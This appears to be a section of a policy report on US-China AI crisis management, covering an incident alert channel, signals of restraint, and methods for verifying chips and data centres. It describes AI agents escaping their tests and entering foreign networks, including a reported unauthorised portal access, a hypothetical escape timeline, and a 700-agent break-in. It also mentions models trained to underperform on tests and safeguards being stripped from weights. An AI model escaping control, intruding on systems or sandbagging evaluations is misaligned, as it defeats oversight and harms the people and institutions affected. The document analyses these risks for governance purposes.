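Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents would justify an alert or what an alert would contain. In the Axios interview that Brown reported, Bessent said that the September talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Xi spoke that month of guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is about what people do with AI and so may not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign network without instructions to do so.

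Newsroom America describes the channel as a way for each nation to report incidents involving its own models, but open-weight models make ownership unclear. If criminals in a third country modify a Chinese model and attack an American bank, the Chinese government may not know about it and may feel no duty to report it. Bessent worries about open Chinese models that are 80 or 90% as powerful as American ones and that anyone can import without guardrails. He also mentioned an episode in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Both the model and the victim were Chinese, so it is hard to say which country should have alerted the other.

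The governments also have not said who will answer. Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither commands the agencies that would investigate a cyberattack or the forces that would respond to one. In September the two countries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reported. An AI agent loose in a military network could fall under either arrangement, and each office might assume the other was handling it.

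The only public guidance on how quickly to send an alert is that it should be prompt. Neither country has promised to acknowledge an alert, share records or shut down the model involved. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement was more demanding because it required the owner of a stray nuclear weapon to make it harmless.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks it could work without strategic trust, since both countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities. That would avoid one of the main Chinese objections to hotlines. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, is less sure that anyone would use the channel well. Lim and Kok also note that companies have no part in it. Private companies run nearly all the leading models, so they would often be the first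 to know about an escape and would hold the best evidence.

### A runaway agent crosses the border

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In a hypothetical case, a similar agent escapes from an American company's test and enters a Chinese ministry's network. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Hours after escape | In the United States | In China |
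|---|---|---|
| **4** | The company has noticed nothing | Engineers find an intruder using American servers |
| **6** | The company discovers the escape | The ministry tells its superiors |
| **10** | The company informs the government | Officials discuss retaliation |
| **13** | The government sends an alert | The duty desk receives it |
| **18** | Investigators are still at work | Senior leaders read it |

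The Americans can't use the channel for the first six hours, because they don't know they have anything to report. China might know first, and its best move would then be to send a question, which the 1971 agreement expressly allowed in nuclear incidents. American officials would have to admit they did not know the answer and say when they would write again. If they stayed silent until they were certain, the Chinese might take their silence for guilt.

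The alert reaches Chinese leaders six hours before they decide what to do if they wait 24 hours, but six hours too late if they wait only 12. The line itself works instantly, and most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to pass the news on. Suppose the company had to call a government desk within an hour of discovering an escape, the desk could send a preliminary warning an hour later without a minister's approval, and the Chinese desk could reach senior leaders in two hours. The leaders would then read the warning at hour 10.

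Chinese officials would also have to believe the alert. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that the intrusion was a deliberate American operation. A bare denial should not change their estimate, because a guilty government would send one too. A useful alert would list the servers the agent was using, describe how to lock it out and confirm that the company had cut off its access. Chinese engineers could check most of this against their own records within hours. Suppose an innocent government would send such a message with probability 0.8, and a guilty one with probability 0.1, because sending it would wreck its own operation. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

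During a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might start 90% sure that the attack was deliberate. The same message would then lower their confidence to about 53%. That might persuade them to investigate for another day, but they could still be ready to retaliate.

Even if they doubt the alert, its instructions for locking out the agent can also limit the damage. This works only while the agent stays where the two countries can act. If it has copied itself to rented computers in a third country, somebody has to persuade that country's government to help, and that government is not on the line between Washington and Beijing. The Hugging Face break-in of July involved a swarm of 700 agents, according to Lim and Kok. With that many, the first list of servers might be out of date before anyone in Beijing had read it.

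### Could the channel make things worse?

A saboteur could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. The Soviet Union used a private channel to deceive the United States in 1962, when Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer who carried messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys, assured the Kennedys that Soviet weapons in Cuba were purely defensive. The lie gained the Soviet Union some time but ruined Bolshakov's usefulness as a messenger. Closing the channel would remove little of the danger, because a government can tell the same lie through an ambassador or a press release. The government receiving an alert should trust it only as far as it can check the claims, rather than treat it as proof of innocence.

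The fear of revealing weaknesses is harder to answer. An alert might show a rival which model escaped, which safeguard failed and how long the company took to notice. The sender can leave out how the agent escaped and report only where it is and how to stop it, some of which the victim would discover anyway. But if the victim would never have found the intrusion, the government would be admitting something it could have kept quiet. Companies that worry about their share price or reputation would also be tempted to say nothing. Both countries will probably report fewer incidents than they know about, so a lack of alerts will be weak evidence that nothing has happened.

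The Chinese comparison with a seat belt applies to AI as well, since a company or an army might run riskier tests if it expected a quick message to calm the other side. But if the channel cut the chance that an escape leads to a confrontation from 10% to 4%, escapes would have to become two and a half times as common to cancel the benefit. Nobody knows these figures for AI. At sea, serious incidents became less frequent after 1972, even though American and Soviet crews could easily have become bolder.

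A channel that exists only on paper could do harm, because officials might count on it and delay other attempts to make contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. Operators of the Moscow-Washington hotline tested it every hour, often by sending each other passages of literature. American and Chinese operators could do something similar and also exchange notices about minor incidents, such as an agent that probed a foreign website and did no damage. If one side stopped replying, the other would find out before a crisis and could ask why.

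## Transparency, verification and visible restraint

Leaders who already expect an attack may not believe even a good alert sent through the incident channel. Governments therefore have to reduce suspicion before a crisis by showing what they intend and letting rivals check what they have built. They can also question their own estimates, which requires nobody else's cooperation.

### What makes a signal believable

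An aggressive state will promise restraint as readily as a peaceful one. A signal of good intentions is therefore convincing only if sending it disadvantages an aggressive state more than a peaceful one, and by enough to deter the aggressor from sending it.

In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings. A state planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those forces far more than one that only wanted to defend itself, and Western governments could watch the tanks leave. Even so, the new American administration spent its first months reviewing whether to trust him.

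Georgi Bolshakov's assurance in 1962 that Soviet weapons in Cuba were purely defensive fails the test, because it was as easy to give with nuclear missiles on their way as without them.

### Restraint by a country that is far ahead

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by showing that it would not use AI to dominate others. Like Fearon, they doubt that AI will necessarily give any country a decisive strategic advantage. Their proposals address a rival's exaggerated fear of what the United States would do with such an advantage.

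A simplified version of the model shows why spending money is not enough to prove restraint. Suppose a preventive attack by the rival would leave the United States 20 points worse off. Dominating the rival would be worth 30 points to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Convincing the rival that it is restrained is then worth 20 points to a restrained government, because it avoids the attack. Doing so is worth 50 points to an aggressive government, which also gets its chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore spend any amount that the restrained one would.

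A penalty for breaking a promise can work better. If the penalty is 10 points, an aggressive government will promise restraint, break its promise and still gain 20. If the penalty is 35, it will keep its promise. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but this matters less when even an aggressive government would keep its promise.

But a large enough penalty is hard to find. A country that dominated the world would worry less about its reputation, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. A leader who sincerely promises restraint may also lose the next election, or may become more ambitious as more becomes possible.

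Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures the United States could start on now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and tighten its oversight of covert action and of secret weapons that AI helped design.

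Proposals for visible restraint have acknowledged weaknesses. Users often get models to do things that developers have forbidden, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. New rules for secret AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are coming. A law's wording could also leave gaps. One earlier bill on war powers covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, and a sudden attack by AI-enabled weapons might not last that long.

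Their more speculative ideas would make the penalty automatic or remove the option of attacking:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked.
- It could arrange for important military or financial systems to shut down if it struck first.

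An aggressive government might take the chips back by force or secretly build weapons without the restriction. An enemy might also fake evidence of an American first strike to trigger the shutdown. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

The best argument for the milder measures is that they can work without completely reassuring a rival. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, leaders accepted 15 points of retaliation to prevent 20 points of harm. If visible restraint lowered their estimate of the chance that a stronger rival would dominate them from 80% to 55%, an attack would prevent only about 14 points of harm, less than the retaliation would cause, so they would hold back.

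American promises might have to cover companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. These military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

### Mazarr's mixture of reassurance and protection

Mazarr relies less on promises. His "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy combines them with better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which matters most to him. Resilience includes protecting AI sites, power grids and other infrastructure, and preserving the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike.

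Reassurance and intelligence are meant to correct false fears. Investment and resilience should limit the damage if those fears persist, because a government that knows it could survive a surprise has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

The parts of the strategy can conflict, though. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other's AI. China might also see continued American investment as a race for dominance. The two governments could perhaps declare their total computing power and keep their backup sites secret, but then neither could be sure the other's declared total was complete.

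### Counting chips and finding data centres

Photographs from Corona satellites, taken without Soviet permission, corrected the mistaken American belief in a missile gap, but checking AI requires more than photographs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that a country uses its declared chips as it says and checking that it has no large undeclared stock. These checks could correct mistaken beliefs about how much a rival can build and whether it is secretly racing.

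*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rate how ready the methods are. The table draws on all three papers.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | Large data centres | Usable now | Small or disguised sites |
| **On-site inspection** | Chips are where the owner says | Usable now | Staged equipment, high cost |
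| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Hidden sites, false declarations | Little preparation needed | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| **Timing a chip's replies** | A chip's rough location | About a year | Chips in transit or storage |
| **Replaying parts of a training run** | How a developer trained a model | Needs research | Code written to fool the check |
| **Metering inside the chip** | How much computing it has done | Needs research | Tampering, older chips without meters |

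*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of advanced AI chips at about 20.2 million. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has identified data centres holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

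A determined government might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding close to 100,000 would be difficult. Counting chips could therefore disprove a claim that China had secretly matched all American computing power, but it could not rule out a smaller secret project that used unusually efficient methods. DeepSeek's R1 has already shown how much such methods can achieve.

A chip's location is easier to check, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the reply doesn't show what the chip is doing.

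Inspectors can see more, but people can deceive them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check identities in advance and test whether the machines run.

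Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods to enforce American export controls, and they hope the experience of using them will help with later international agreements. The methods are unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who regard those controls as containment. Reassuring them would require American data centres to accept similar checks.

### Hardware that could prove a limit

Ordinary inspections may reveal how a country builds its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would let a country prove a claim without revealing the details. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip with access to all the data and instructions passing in and out of the first.

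The guarantee processor would sign its records with a secret key. Many processors could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. The rival would learn that the model was below the limit, but not by how much. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key, and the processor could no longer sign records. The owners could also agree to settings that make the hardware enforce a rule, such as stopping unlicensed training runs above a certain size.

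Each country would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. In a companion report, *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest sending all data through two guarantee processors, one made by each side, which would lock the device if they disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a thief might need only one tampered device to steal a model.

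The countries would also have to agree on what to prove. A limit on computing power would not stop progress from better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie expect the leading country to prefer a narrower promise, such as not undermining other countries' nuclear deterrents. The trailing country may want a limit on the lead itself, because it would be too weak to bargain by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

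No country has such a system today. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that strong physical security could take several years. Metering inside chips is a simpler idea, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Fear of a rival's superintelligence could cause a war well before then.

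Other researchers are looking for methods that don't require new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers screening all requests to models for signs of forbidden research. Such screening would be extremely intrusive and would miss any work done on unmonitored chips.

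### Shared tests and unofficial talks

Estimates of how far China lags in AI vary widely, partly because testers measure different things. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods under the same conditions, they would have fewer reasons to disagree about what a model can do. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing methods. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls for joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing.

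The two sides could share test procedures and scoring rules but keep the final questions secret. A government could still submit a weaker model than its best, or one trained to do badly. Tests of hacking or biological weapons skills are especially sensitive, because they reveal what the tester fears and may show how to bring out a dangerous ability. Methods for checking that an agent stays inside its test environment would be safer to share first, since neither country gains if the other's agents escape.

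Unofficial dialogues can correct misunderstandings about words and intentions. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began theirs in October 2019, more than four years before the Chinese and American governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva. By June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology. Agreed definitions could help officials who now use "super intelligence" in one language and "AI" in the other.

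Ideas from such talks have sometimes reached governments. After leaving the Manhattan Project, Joseph Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. American participants argued in the 1960s that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and some Soviet scientists repeated the argument at home. The two governments limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, though the defences' high cost and doubtful performance also influenced the decision.

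Participants in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments, and those who depend on official approval may simply repeat official positions. Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the Tsinghua report, expects little openness about nuclear and other strategic weapons soon. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, thinks the military contest is more than a security dilemma, because each country also wants to use AI to shift the balance in its favour. If Qi is right, part of the rivalry would remain even if both countries corrected their false beliefs.

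### Challenging one's own estimates

A government can set up an internal red team, a group whose job is to argue against the accepted view of a threat. Such a team could have asked in 1958 why analysts expected 500 Soviet missiles after so few tests. It needs no access to the rival state and reveals nothing to it.

But a badly chosen group can replace one error with another. In 1976, after Wohlstetter had accused American intelligence of underestimating Soviet forces, the CIA's director let a panel of outside experts write a competing estimate. Most members of the panel, known as Team B, already thought the CIA was too complacent. Team B predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfires, a new bomber, by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

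A government could reduce this danger by appointing one group to argue that the threat is larger than analysts think and another to argue that it is smaller. Each group should say in advance what evidence would prove it wrong, and officials could check its predictions a year later.

Leaders may also stop listening to people whose job is to disagree. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

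### When openness helps the wrong side

Openness can give a rival secrets to copy and targets to attack, but the danger depends on what is disclosed. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring them gives away little. Their security systems, the design of a new model and the location of backup sites are more valuable to a saboteur or a competitor. Until hardware can protect such details, governments will have to accept rougher checks or show some inspectors more than they would like to.

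Accurate news can also intensify a close race, as some of the models described earlier predict. Instead of publishing exact scores, two governments could reduce this risk by proving that they are both below an agreed limit, which would not necessarily reveal who is ahead. This would not help much in 2026, when companies publish their results within hours of releasing an AI model, but it could matter for models that they keep secret.

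A state that means harm may welcome an agreement because it makes its rival relax. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections that might have caught the violation. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could similarly let some of its AI chips "go missing" and deny knowing where they went.

The safety of an agreement depends on how quickly others would catch a cheat. Suppose one country's secret project needs 12 months to gain a dangerous lead, and monitoring has a 20% chance of exposing it each month. The chance of catching it in time is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If faster AI progress cuts the project to three months, the chance falls to about 49%. The other country would then need much better monitoring, or enough protection and computing power of its own to survive being deceived.
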